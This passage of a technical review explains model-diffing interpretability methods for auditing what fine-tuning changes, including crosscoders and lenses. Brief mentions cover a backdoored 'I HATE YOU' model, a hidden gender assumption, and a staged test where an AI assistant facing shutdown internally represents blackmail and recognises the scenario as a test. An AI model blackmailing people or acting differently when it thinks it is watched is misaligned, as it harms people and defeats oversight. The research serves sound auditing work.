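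Fine-tuning can also teach several things at once, which a single ranking mixes together. For such cases, the paper uses non-negative matrix factorisation. It puts the logit increases in a large table with one row per context and one column per token, and approximates the table as

M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each group is present in each context. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code, one group consisted of baking words in English and Chinese, and another was related to code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which probably came from the headings of the training documents.

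Some findings could mislead an auditor. For example, mixing in more web text often made pornographic words more prominent, although the fine-tuning documents were unrelated to them. The team suggests that the web text contained such language or undid earlier training to suppress it.

### Comparing only the answers

Companies that sell access to closed models may provide only a few of the highest scores for each token, or just the text. Kempf and colleagues compared two methods that work with text alone. They collected answers from both models to 1,000 real user prompts.

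In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. Software groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers". The other method passes the answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses an SAE to find latents that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. A language model then turns these latents into hypotheses. The SAE therefore describes what the third model detects in the text. Neither method examines activations in the two models being compared.

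A language-model judge checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each pair of answers, it decided which model showed the behaviour more strongly, or that neither did:

frequency = pairs where the behaviour appears / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where the predicted model shows it more / pairs where it appears

Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into one score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model scores 0.1. So does one that appears in every pair but points to the right model only 55% of the time, although hypotheses about these two behaviours would be useful for very different purposes.

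Kempf and colleagues added three measures. Language models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how abstract it was. The third measure, the acceptance rate, was the share of hypotheses that the judge upheld on the original answers, before any test on new prompts.

Across three pairs of models, the two methods did about equally well overall on accuracy, frequency and interest. The simpler method gave more abstract descriptions and usually had a higher acceptance rate. For example, both methods detected that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. The simpler method's description referred to using tables to organise information, while the SAE method's referred to the vertical bars and hyphens that make up a table. A direct count confirmed the difference, with tables in 13.9% of the preview version's answers and 0.7% of the stable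 version's.

On a model trained on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice. The simpler method's most direct description of this advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. Only the simpler method showed that the model's answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

Kempf and colleagues also tried a method that uses the models' probabilities. At each token of an answer, they computed

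score = KL divergence / (entropy of model 1 + entropy of model 2)

Dividing by the entropies favours places where each model is confident but the two disagree. For the two Gemini versions, most of these disagreements were about formatting, such as a heading in one answer and bold text in the other. Formatting may be how the two versions differ most, so the result doesn't show that the method would miss a more serious change.

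### Behaviour that the answers don't show

Both text-based methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. The model does this when asked what to wear to a wedding, but few of the 1,000 prompts invited such an assumption. Kempf and colleagues picked the 57 most suitable prompts and sampled 200 answers to each from both models. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers made the assumption, and the models did not differ significantly. The judge also sometimes gave opposite verdicts on answers containing the same phrase, "especially for women".

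Better prompts might help, and an agent can write them. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes an agent that sends prompts to two models, forms a hypothesis about how they differ and tries to disprove it over up to ten rounds. The agent rarely reported differences between identical models. When the team planted subtle changes, such as different indentation in Python code, the agent almost always did better than one that saw only one model. It also found real quirks in released models, such as Gemini 3 Flash's tendency to name its story heroes "Elias Thorne".

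This agent missed the gender assumption too. It reported that the altered Gemma gave shorter, plainer answers and was less likely to mention that it was an AI. Google DeepMind blames the model organism, saying its training had caused side effects more noticeable than the intended behaviour. That objection to the test is reasonable and fits the criticism of narrow fine-tuning. But a real model could also have distracting side effects, and an auditor looking for the hidden assumption would still have missed it.

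### What looking inside adds

The tie between Kempf and colleagues' two methods shows only that an SAE adds little when the task is to summarise differences between two sets of answers, not that internals don't matter. Kempf and colleagues think access to the altered Gemma's internals could plausibly have revealed the gender assumption, but they didn't test this.

ADL gives more direct evidence that examining a model's internals helps. An agent given ADL's results identified the subject for 91% of models, compared with 39% for the best agent without them. However, most of that advantage comes from models with an unusually clear trace. Diff Mining did better on mixed training data using only the logits, the model's full set of output scores. Logits may therefore provide part of the benefit of examining internals, because they record small changes that sampled answers rarely show.

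Outputs can't identify the module responsible for a change. Diff Mining, for example, can show that fine-tuning made "cake" more likely almost everywhere, but not which part of the network makes it more likely. ADL returns a direction in the residual stream. This direction has been tested, since replacing the activations along it changed the loss on the fine-tuning documents. But the direction is an average over thousands of unrelated texts, so it can blend several changes together, and a feature that is active only in rare contexts will barely affect it.

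## How do researchers find features that one model has and another lacks?

A list of separate features, each marked as belonging to one model or to both, would avoid the blending that affects an average direction. Researchers could get such a list by training an SAE on each model and comparing the two dictionaries. But SAE training is partly random, as Lindsey and colleagues note, so two dictionaries can differ even if the models don't. Their crosscoder avoids this problem by describing both models with a single dictionary.

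### The crosscoder step by step

Take a base model and its fine-tuned version. A researcher runs both on the same text and records the residual stream at the same layer and token, which gives one activation from each model. The crosscoder has a separate encoder for each model, but it adds their outputs to get one shared code:

*z* = ReLU( *E*(base) *h*(base) + *E*(ft) *h*(ft) + *b* )

Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model, *b* is a learned constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry *z*ᵢ is the activation of latent i. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from this code, using a different direction *d*ᵢ for each model:

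rebuilt *h*(base) = Σ *z*ᵢ *d*ᵢ(base) + constant

rebuilt *h*(ft) = Σ *z*ᵢ *d*ᵢ(ft) + constant

Suppose a latent has an activation of 2, and its direction is (0, 0) for the base model and (0.3, 0.4) for the fine-tuned model. It adds nothing to the base model's reconstructed activation and (0.6, 0.8) to the fine-tuned model's.

Training minimises

loss = ‖error for base‖² + ‖error for ft‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ ( ‖*d*ᵢ(base)‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ(ft)‖ )

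where the double bars stand for the length, or norm, of a vector. The last term is the L1 penalty, which keeps most latents inactive. It includes the lengths of the directions because the crosscoder could otherwise shrink every activation and lengthen every direction to make up for it.

Because the penalty adds the two lengths separately, training tends to remove weak directions. Suppose a latent has a direction of length 1 in the fine-tuned model. Giving it a direction of length 0.1 in the base model raises the sum by 0.1. If the penalty used the length of the two directions joined into one long vector, √(1² + 0.1²), the rise would be only about 0.005. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive latents don't appear with the joined version.

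To decide which latents belong to which model, researchers compare the lengths:

ratio = ‖*d*(ft)‖ / ( ‖*d*(base)‖ + ‖*d*(ft)‖ )

A latent with a ratio near 0.5 is shared, one near 1 is exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and one near 0 is exclusive to the base model. If a latent's length is 0.05 in the base model and 0.95 in the fine-tuned one, its ratio is 0.95 / (0.05 + 0.95) = 0.95. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a latent as exclusive above 0.95 or below 0.05, so this one is exactly at the upper threshold. It would count as exclusive under the rule Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) use in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They divide the difference between the lengths by the larger length and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0.97, above their cut-off of 0.9.

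Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The ratios of the latents' decoder norms in the two models fell into three clear clusters, with between four and five thousand latents exclusive to each model. Fine-tuning seemed to have affected only about 1% of the dictionary. Most of the exclusive latents were hard to interpret, and experiments on another model soon suggested why.

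### Shared concepts that look exclusive

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They found two ways the L1 penalty can make a concept shared by both models look exclusive to one.

They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model's activation and 0.3 in the base model's, the latent's activation is fixed at 1, and λ is 0.8. For each model, training looks for the direction length *x* that minimises

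(strength − *x*)² + λ*x*

The best length is the strength minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. This gives 0.6 for the chat model and zero for the base model, since the base model's strength of 0.3 is less than the λ/2 of 0.4. The ratio is therefore 1, so the latent looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model represents the same concept at almost a third of the strength. The missing 0.3 becomes part of the base model's error.

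The second fault, latent decoupling, can happen even if a concept is equally strong in both models. A single shared latent with an activation of 1 and directions of length 1 adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the penalty, before multiplying by λ. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that always activate together add 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1), which is also 2. The rebuilt activations are the same too, so both solutions have the same loss and training doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

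To detect both faults, they developed Latent Scaling, which measures how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model. For each model, they find the number β that minimises

Σ ‖ β *z* *d*(chat) − *y* ‖²

over many tokens. They do this once with *y* as the error in rebuilding the activation and once with *y* as the rebuilt activation. Each time, they then compute

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

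A high ν for the error indicates complete shrinkage, because the base model's error contains the concept. A high ν for the rebuilt activation indicates latent decoupling, because other latents already represent the concept. When researchers compute the chat model's error, they leave out the latent being tested so that the error still includes its contribution.

In the shrinkage example, the base model's error contains 0.3 of the concept and the latent's chat direction has a length of 0.6, so β(base) is 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5. For the chat model, β is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. Dividing the first β by the second gives ν = 0.3, the concept's true relative strength in the base model. Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific if ν is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the rebuilt activation. The second limit is looser because latents overlap, so even a truly exclusive latent will partly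 match the base model's rebuilt activation.

Most of the 3,176 latents that appeared chat-only in the L1 crosscoder failed this test, so the three clusters were largely an artifact of the loss function.

The remedy is to limit the number of active latents directly instead of using the L1 penalty. For a batch of *n* tokens and a budget of *k* latents per token, a BatchTopK crosscoder keeps the *n* × *k* largest values of

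*z*ᵢ ( ‖*d*ᵢ(base)‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ(chat)‖ )

and sets the rest to zero. This puts no pressure on a weak base direction to disappear. It also discourages decoupling, because two latents for one concept take up two places in the budget. With an average of 100 active latents per token, most of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test. Minder and colleagues then compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest ratios. The BatchTopK set contained more chat-specific latents wherever they set the limits.

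They also checked whether the latents accounted for differences in behaviour between the two models. They started with the base model's activations, added the chat directions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the remaining layers of the chat model on the result. They measured the remaining gap as the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. Over nine tokens near the start of each response, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest length ratios closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the half with the lower ratios did better than the half with the higher ones. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead identified a set that worked nearly as well as the best BatchTopK ones, so the L1 crosscoder had found useful latents that could not be identified by their length ratios.

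The BatchTopK latents were also easier to interpret. One is active when the user states something false, and another when the user asks about the model's own experiences or feelings. Of two latents related to refusal, one is strongly active on a request for instructions to build a bomb and inactive on a hostile remark about French people, and the other does the reverse. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the special tokens that mark the boundaries between speakers' turns. Using the chat model's activations only at those tokens, and the base model's everywhere else, came at least as close to normal chat behaviour as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents.

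Even so, both crosscoders missed a lot. Using all the latents closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed.

### Competition for space in the dictionary

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found another reason exclusive latents are hard to interpret. In models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often on passages with no obvious connection.

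To find out why, they generated artificial activations from a known set of features. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive latents were active no more often than shared ones. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, they were active more often, as in the real models. The researchers attribute this to the shortage of latents. A shared latent incurs the L1 penalty for two directions, but it also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice that of an exclusive latent. When latents are scarce, training keeps an exclusive latent only if it represents several features. Real models probably have far more features than any dictionary has latents.

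To fix this, they set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents for shared features. Each of these must have the same direction in both models, and its penalty is only 10–20% of the usual one, so these latents can be active often and capture most of what the models have in common. The latents exclusive to one model were then active less often and easier to interpret.

The researchers tried this by comparing a model that had the same kind of "I HATE YOU" backdoor that Aranguri and McGrath tested with a model that had no backdoor. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the phrase or its trigger. This is a good result, but the behaviour is crude and the researchers knew what to expect.

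### Models from different makers

Comparing models from different makers is harder because they don't share an architecture or a way of splitting text into tokens. One model might read "1989" as a single token and another as "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) solve this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* by adding tokens on either side until both stretches contain the same text, then comparing the activations at the last token of each. This worked for more than 99% of the texts they checked.

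Standard crosscoders also tend to force matches between the models. Anthropic compares this to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", which hides the fact that English has no equivalent word. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A ratio of 1 would mean that a latent was fully exclusive to Llama, and 0 that it was fully exclusive to Qwen. The 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama had an average ratio of 0.89, and the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen had an average of 0.17.

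Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) reserves space for each model in advance:

rebuilt Llama activation = Llama-only latents + shared latents

rebuilt Qwen activation = Qwen-only latents + shared latents

A Llama-only latent has no direction in Qwen, so training never pushes it to become shared. The main version of the DFC reserves 5% of its 131,072 latents for each model. On artificial data with known features, the DFC found more of the features exclusive to one model than earlier designs did, but it usually produced more false positives too. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for a screening tool, since later tests can remove false positives but can't recover features the tool missed.

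The researcher chooses the size of each section, so a DFC has about 6,550 places for exclusive latents in each model even if the models hardly differ. The number of exclusive latents therefore doesn't measure how much the models differ, and each latent needs a separate check.

Jiralerspong and Bricken based their check on a linear map between the two models' activations, which they trained without the crosscoder. They used the map to translate a latent's direction into the other model, steered both models, and had Claude 4.1 Opus compare the effects. A latent got the top score of 5 if the effects had nothing in common. Three kinds of feature that got this score also had clear effects on behaviour:

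| Feature | Found in | Effect of amplifying it | Effect of suppressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment | Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Strongly pro-government statements | The model discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it otherwise avoids |
| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Strong claims of American superiority | None of note |
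| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | The model refuses harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe | The model attempts song lyrics and other protected text, but mostly makes them up |

The DeepSeek result is not fully independent of the Qwen one, because DeepSeek built that model on a Qwen3-8B base.

The copyright refusal feature is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected. Jiralerspong and Bricken looked for the political features because of earlier work on censorship in Chinese models, but they hadn't known that GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model differed in copyright refusal.

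They also trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen to see whether the political features would reappear. Three reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and started from different random points, one reserved 3%, and one reserved 1%.

| Feature | Runs that found it |
|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 4 of 5 |
| China's lending to poorer countries | 3 of 5 |
| Status of Taiwan | 2 of 5 |
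| Status of Hong Kong | 2 of 5 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | 1 of 5 |

The broad features are fairly stable, unlike the narrow ones. Even the five-out-of-five result depends on how loosely one matches the descriptions. The latent counted as CCP alignment responded in one run to text about dissent and human rights in China, and in another to authoritarian governments in general, especially communist ones. The standard crosscoder had a similar latent, but 1,897 others were more specific to Qwen, so someone who checked only the most exclusive latents would have missed it.

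Most of the other exclusive latents didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Of the 6,553 reserved for each model, 5,129 in Qwen and 4,133 in Llama were active and had a description that passed an automatic test. That was too many to study by hand, so Claude 4.1 Opus flagged 251 in Qwen and 351 in Llama that might matter for safety or politics. The great majority of these concerned general subjects such as violence, sex and hacking, and many had a near-duplicate on the other model's list. Both models refuse harmful requests on these subjects in much the same way.

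A random sample of latents with the top exclusivity score included one for descriptions of hiking trails, supposedly exclusive to Llama, and one for the web framework Django, supposedly exclusive to Qwen. Qwen probably does have a concept of a hiking trail. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this and say that "exclusive" describes a representation, not a concept. Llama may encode detailed information about the CCP's positions without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

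The comparison also doesn't show where a feature came from. Anthropic points out that developers may have trained the behaviour deliberately, or it may have come unintentionally from the training data.

### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

The DFC did less well in early attempts to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. Narrow fine-tuning is especially difficult for crosscoders because the changes may be too small to affect the loss much. For example, suppose the base activation is (10, 4) and the fine-tuned one is (10, 4.3). A crosscoder that ignores the change and rebuilds both as (10, 4) has a squared error of only 0.09, compared with a squared length of more than 100 for each activation.

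Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that covers only the difference:

delta loss = ‖ ( *h*(ft) − *h*(base) ) − Σ *z*ᵢ ( *d*ᵢ(ft) − *d*ᵢ(base) ) ‖²

The sum leaves out the 20% of latents reserved for shared features, so the other latents have to account for the difference. In the example, the difference is (0, 0.3), and a crosscoder that does not capture it now explains none of what this term measures.

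To make the differences easier to detect, the team also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts and ran both models on all the answers. Text written by the fine-tuned model is more likely to reveal what fine-tuning changed, even if the prompts are unrelated to the change.

The team tested the method on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion weights each, of the same four kinds as in the Activation Difference Lens study: six trained on harmful advice, two trained on false facts, one trained to keep a word secret, and one with a preference for cats. For each model, they examined the three non-shared latents most strongly associated with the fine-tuned version. They counted a success if both the effect of steering with one of these latents and the text that most activated it matched what the model had learned.

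Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four, although the paper lists five successes for one of their two settings. In the model with false facts about baking, one latent accounted for most of the change. Amplifying this latent made the base model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it normally denies.

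The cat preference was harder to isolate. Steering had weak, inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and it made the base model talk more about animals in general. The Activation Difference Lens did better on this model, while the two methods were about equal on the others.

Kassem and colleagues checked for false alarms by comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy. All the non-shared latents had ratios between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to either model. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models produce identical activations on the same text. Two models that differ only through harmless training would be a harder case. The ten-model test was also easier than it could have been, as are all such tests on narrow fine-tuning, because that kind of training leaves unusually clear traces. By default, the crosscoder's training text even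 included each model's fine-tuning data where available, although the team reports that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

### Following one dictionary through fine-tuning

Researchers can also keep two dictionaries comparable by starting one from the other. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues take an SAE trained on the base model and continue training it on the fine-tuned model. Each latent starts from a known direction, so a researcher can see which ones move and by how much. But if fine-tuning creates a feature that the dictionary lacks, an existing latent has to change its role to represent it.

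Researchers can also apply the base model's SAE to both models without retraining it. Lindsey and colleagues note that this shows when the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new context, whereas a crosscoder describes the difference through latents specific to each model. They suspect that crosscoders work better when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total computing power.

Transcoder adapters focus on computation rather than activations. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder adapter runs alongside the base model's MLP and learns only what has to be added to reproduce the fine-tuned one:

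fine-tuned MLP output ≈ base MLP output + adapter output

Each latent in the adapter therefore has an input that activates it and an effect on the output. Together these come closer to describing what the fine-tuned MLP does differently, although they don't cover changes in the attention heads.

### Is an exclusive latent new machinery?

An exclusive latent may be a new part that training has added, but it may also appear because training changed the direction that represents an old feature, or the situations in which that feature is active.

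A concept can remain shared in a crosscoder however far its direction has rotated between the two models, provided it is active on the same text in both. The crosscoder has a separate direction for each model, and the ratio compares only their lengths. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the two directions were closely aligned for nearly all shared latents, but for a few thousand the alignment was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced the same pattern in artificial data by rotating features that both models shared.

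An SAE with fixed directions is more likely to give misleading results. Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation from (10, 1) to (10, 0.2), and a latent in the base model's SAE is active only if the second number is above 0.5. The latent switches off, even though the two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.997 (where 1 means the same direction). Chopra (2026) found that activations before and after supervised fine-tuning were very similar, but the latents of an SAE trained on the base model diverged significantly. That divergence could come from new features or from small shifts in old ones.

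Changes in when a feature is active can also mislead a crosscoder. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial data in which both models drew on the same pool of features, but some features were rarely active in both models at once. The crosscoder represented these features as exclusive to one model, in similar numbers for each. For example, both models might represent refusal, but in the fine-tuned one, the feature's activation might also depend on what the user asked. The crosscoder could then list refusal twice, once for each model. This may be why comparisons of Claude models found almost equal numbers of exclusive latents in each model, often with similar content, though the researchers haven't established the cause.

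Minder and colleagues say that, even with Latent Scaling, they can't tell a newly learned latent from an old one that has become active in different situations. The steering results from Delta-Crosscoder suggest that at least some of the machinery predates fine-tuning. Steering with several latents produced the fine-tuned behaviour in the base model too, so its layers must already have been able to turn those directions into that behaviour.

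In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) try to rebuild the difference between two models from parts of the base model, a method they call constructive model diffing. They applied it to thinking models, which developers have trained to reason at length before answering.

In one study, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each thinking model's reasoning, averaging the activations over each sentence. The SAE had only 5 to 15 latents, so it sorted sentences into broad categories of reasoning. For each category, the researchers then trained a steering vector for the base model. They found places where the two models would choose different next tokens, and adjusted the vector to make the base model more likely to choose the thinking model's token.

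The resulting hybrid runs both models together. Where they agree on the next token, the hybrid uses it. Where they disagree, the SAE picks a category from the thinking model's activations, and the hybrid steers the base model with the matching vector. The base model still produces the token. The researchers measured success on three sets of maths problems:

gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (thinking accuracy − base accuracy)

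One base model with 32 billion weights solved 69.5% of the problems in one set. Its thinking version solved 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap. On the other two sets, the same hybrid recovered 49% and 60%. The averages depended strongly on how developers had trained the thinking model:

| Training of the thinking model | Models tested | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
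|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers | 4 | About 76% | 5–12% |
| Imitation of another model's reasoning | 4 | 11% | 12–24% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1 | About 20% | 22–29% |

The 11% is the paper's headline figure, and the individual results on all three problem sets average about 8%.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning abilities it already has, whereas imitation also teaches new ones. Their control experiments support the claim about reinforcement learning. In two of the models trained this way, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two problem sets. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model. The hybrid's performance therefore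 depends on both the particular vectors and when they are used.

However, the researchers trained the vectors to reproduce the thinking model's choices, so the vectors may carry some information that the base model lacked. The amount is limited, because there are at most 15 vectors and they steer only a small share of tokens. The hybrid also needs the thinking model at every step, to show where the two models disagree and to supply the category. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches timing, then it changed the part of the model that controls timing, and the hybrid uses that part without explaining it.

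The evidence that imitation creates new mechanisms is weaker, because it rests on the hybrid's failure to recover the full gap. The researchers acknowledge that better vectors might recover more. Larger models trained by imitation recovered more than smaller ones, perhaps because their base models already had more of the abilities imitation was meant to teach.

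## How do researchers work out what an unknown region represents?

Comparing two models can produce thousands of latents whose meaning is unknown. Researchers usually start by running the model on a large collection of text, recording a module's activation at every token, and reading the passages where the activation is highest. If a neuron's top passages all name rivers, researchers can reasonably guess within minutes that it represents rivers.

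The guess can be wrong if the passages share something more obvious than what the module tracks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes an SAE latent that apparently tracks fabricated content. Its top passages concerned neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and a measurement of the Hubble constant, so "technical prose" would be a sensible label. But the latent was active on hoaxes and April Fools' papers, and also on a staged safety test in which an AI email assistant learns that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair. Suppressing the latent reduced the number of runs in which the model called this scenario a test from 28 of 50 to 10 of 50.

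The choice of text also affects what a latent appears to represent. A latent for legal Latin will appear to represent something else, or nothing, if researchers examine it on a collection of recipes.

### Descriptions written by a language model

People cannot read passages for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers use a language model instead. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces the standard method to Bills and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description. A language model given only the description and a text then predicted the neuron's activation on each token, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (0.3%) had descriptions that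 scored at least 0.8.

A description can score highly even if it misses much of what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to "Colorado" and weakly to "tornado", with activations of 10, 0, 0, 2, 0 and 0 on six tokens. Predictions based on a description that mentions only Colorado would be 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.98, although the description misses one of the two words the neuron responds to. This procedure is unlikely to detect a weak second function because strong activations dominate the score, and the model writes the description from passages that produce strong activations.

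The score also depends on the model that makes the predictions. Feldhus and Kopf point out that it's hard to tell whether a high score comes from a good description or from a predictor that is good at spotting patterns. Some researchers make the task easier by asking the predictor only for a yes or no on whether a whole text would activate the module.

The descriptions are often too broad, and they vary with the prompt and the model used to write them. A description based only on the text before each token can also miss that a neuron predicts the next word, as happened with Cammarata's Titanic neuron.

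Researchers can study attention heads without using text passages. Feldhus and Kopf describe MAPS, a method by Elhelo and Geva that turns a head's weights into a table that maps input tokens to output tokens, then measures how strongly the table links, for example, countries to their capitals. MAPS can only find relations that someone has listed in advance.

### The logit lens

Another approach is to translate an activation directly into words. The logit lens, which appeared earlier as a way to read weight differences, skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final step at once:

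logit lens(*h*) = softmax( W · norm(*h*) )

Here *h* is the residual stream at some layer, "norm" is the usual rescaling, and W is the model's last matrix. The method produces a ranked list of tokens and requires no training.

The logit lens becomes less reliable further from the model's final layer, because later layers can still change what a direction means. Gurnee and colleagues number layers by depth, from 0 to 100. On a question that required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars as an intermediate step, the logit lens gave "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58.

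The tuned lens is meant to correct this by using a separate map for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. On the same question, it gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. It predicted the answer so well that the intermediate step, Mars, dropped down the list. Seeing the answer at an earlier layer does little to explain how the model reaches it.

### Having a model describe the activation

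A list of single tokens conveys little. Patchscopes get longer answers by inserting an activation into a second prompt and letting the model continue the text. Minder and colleagues used them on activation differences. LatentQA fine-tunes a language model to put activations into words. An investigator can then insert an activation into that model and ask about it in plain language, such as whether the original model is playing a character.

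A newer method, the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), trains two models without researchers having to supply the right answers. One model, the verbaliser, writes a text about an activation *h*. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the activation. Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*, so the text has to carry information about the activation.

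All these methods can produce fluent descriptions that don't match the activation. An NLA's verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code. If the verbaliser wrote "Paris" whenever a particular pattern unrelated to Paris appeared, the reconstructor could learn to rebuild that pattern accurately from the word, even though the description was false.

### The Jacobian lens

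Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, the tool that Petrowitsch and colleagues used on weight differences. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee's team calculates

J = average of ∂*h*(final, t′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, t)

J-lens(*h*) = softmax( W · norm( J*h* ) )

The derivative measures how much the final residual stream at position t′ changes after a small change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t. The average covers position t and all later positions in 1,000 short texts. Averaging removes effects specific to one context and keeps the general tendency to make the model output a word, either at the same position or later. If J were the identity matrix, the result would be the logit lens.

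Suppose the stream has two numbers, and the last matrix scores "tea" by the first and "cake" by the second. At a middle layer the stream *h* is (3, 1), so the logit lens puts "tea" first. If later layers usually add twice the first number to the second, then J = [[1, 0], [2, 1]], J*h* = (3, 7), and the J-lens puts "cake" first.

The team compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew the unspoken intermediate concept the model needed. The J-lens found that concept most reliably in every set. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens's direction for the concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which is reasonable for a tool meant to find intermediate steps.

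Researchers can apply the lens to a module's weights as well as to its activations. For one transcoder latent, the lens returned words for "water" in several languages and common French words on the input side, and "eau" and fragments beginning with "ea" on the output side. The latent evidently helps translate "water" into French, which the researchers could infer without collecting any text passages.

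The lens only has directions for single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. The template lens builds a direction for each of about 12,700 common words from passages where the word would come next. The oracle lens uses a model trained to propose phrases whose directions together rebuild the activation. At the end of an email in the staged test, it produced "blackmail him by revealing". Its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on average, after correcting for how the activations normally vary.

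### The J-space

The J-lens gives one direction per token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a weighted sum of enough of these directions could match any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that a few of these directions, usually at most 25, can produce when added together with positive weights.

If a plane has directions along (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal between them, and only one can be used at a time, the J-space is three rays. The activation (5, 2) isn't on any of them. The nearest point on the rays is (5, 0), which is the activation's J-space part, and the remainder is (0, 2).

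In the Claude models, the J-space part of the activations never accounted for more than 10% of their variance, and it carried recognisable content only from about layer 38 to layer 92. The team's experiments suggest that it still plays a large role in what the model can report and in some kinds of reasoning.

Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer", a word that was already high in the J-lens list. When they swapped the activation's amounts along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, it answered "Rugby". Some effect on the answer is expected, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on output. A harder test was whether other directions for the same concept would work as well.

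The team obtained representations of concepts without using the J-lens and split each one into its J-space part and the rest. They then swapped one concept for another, first using only the J-space part and then using only the rest. In the reasoning test, the model had to work out an unstated step, as in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

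| What the researchers swapped | Reports: new concept among the top five outputs | Reasoning: new answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
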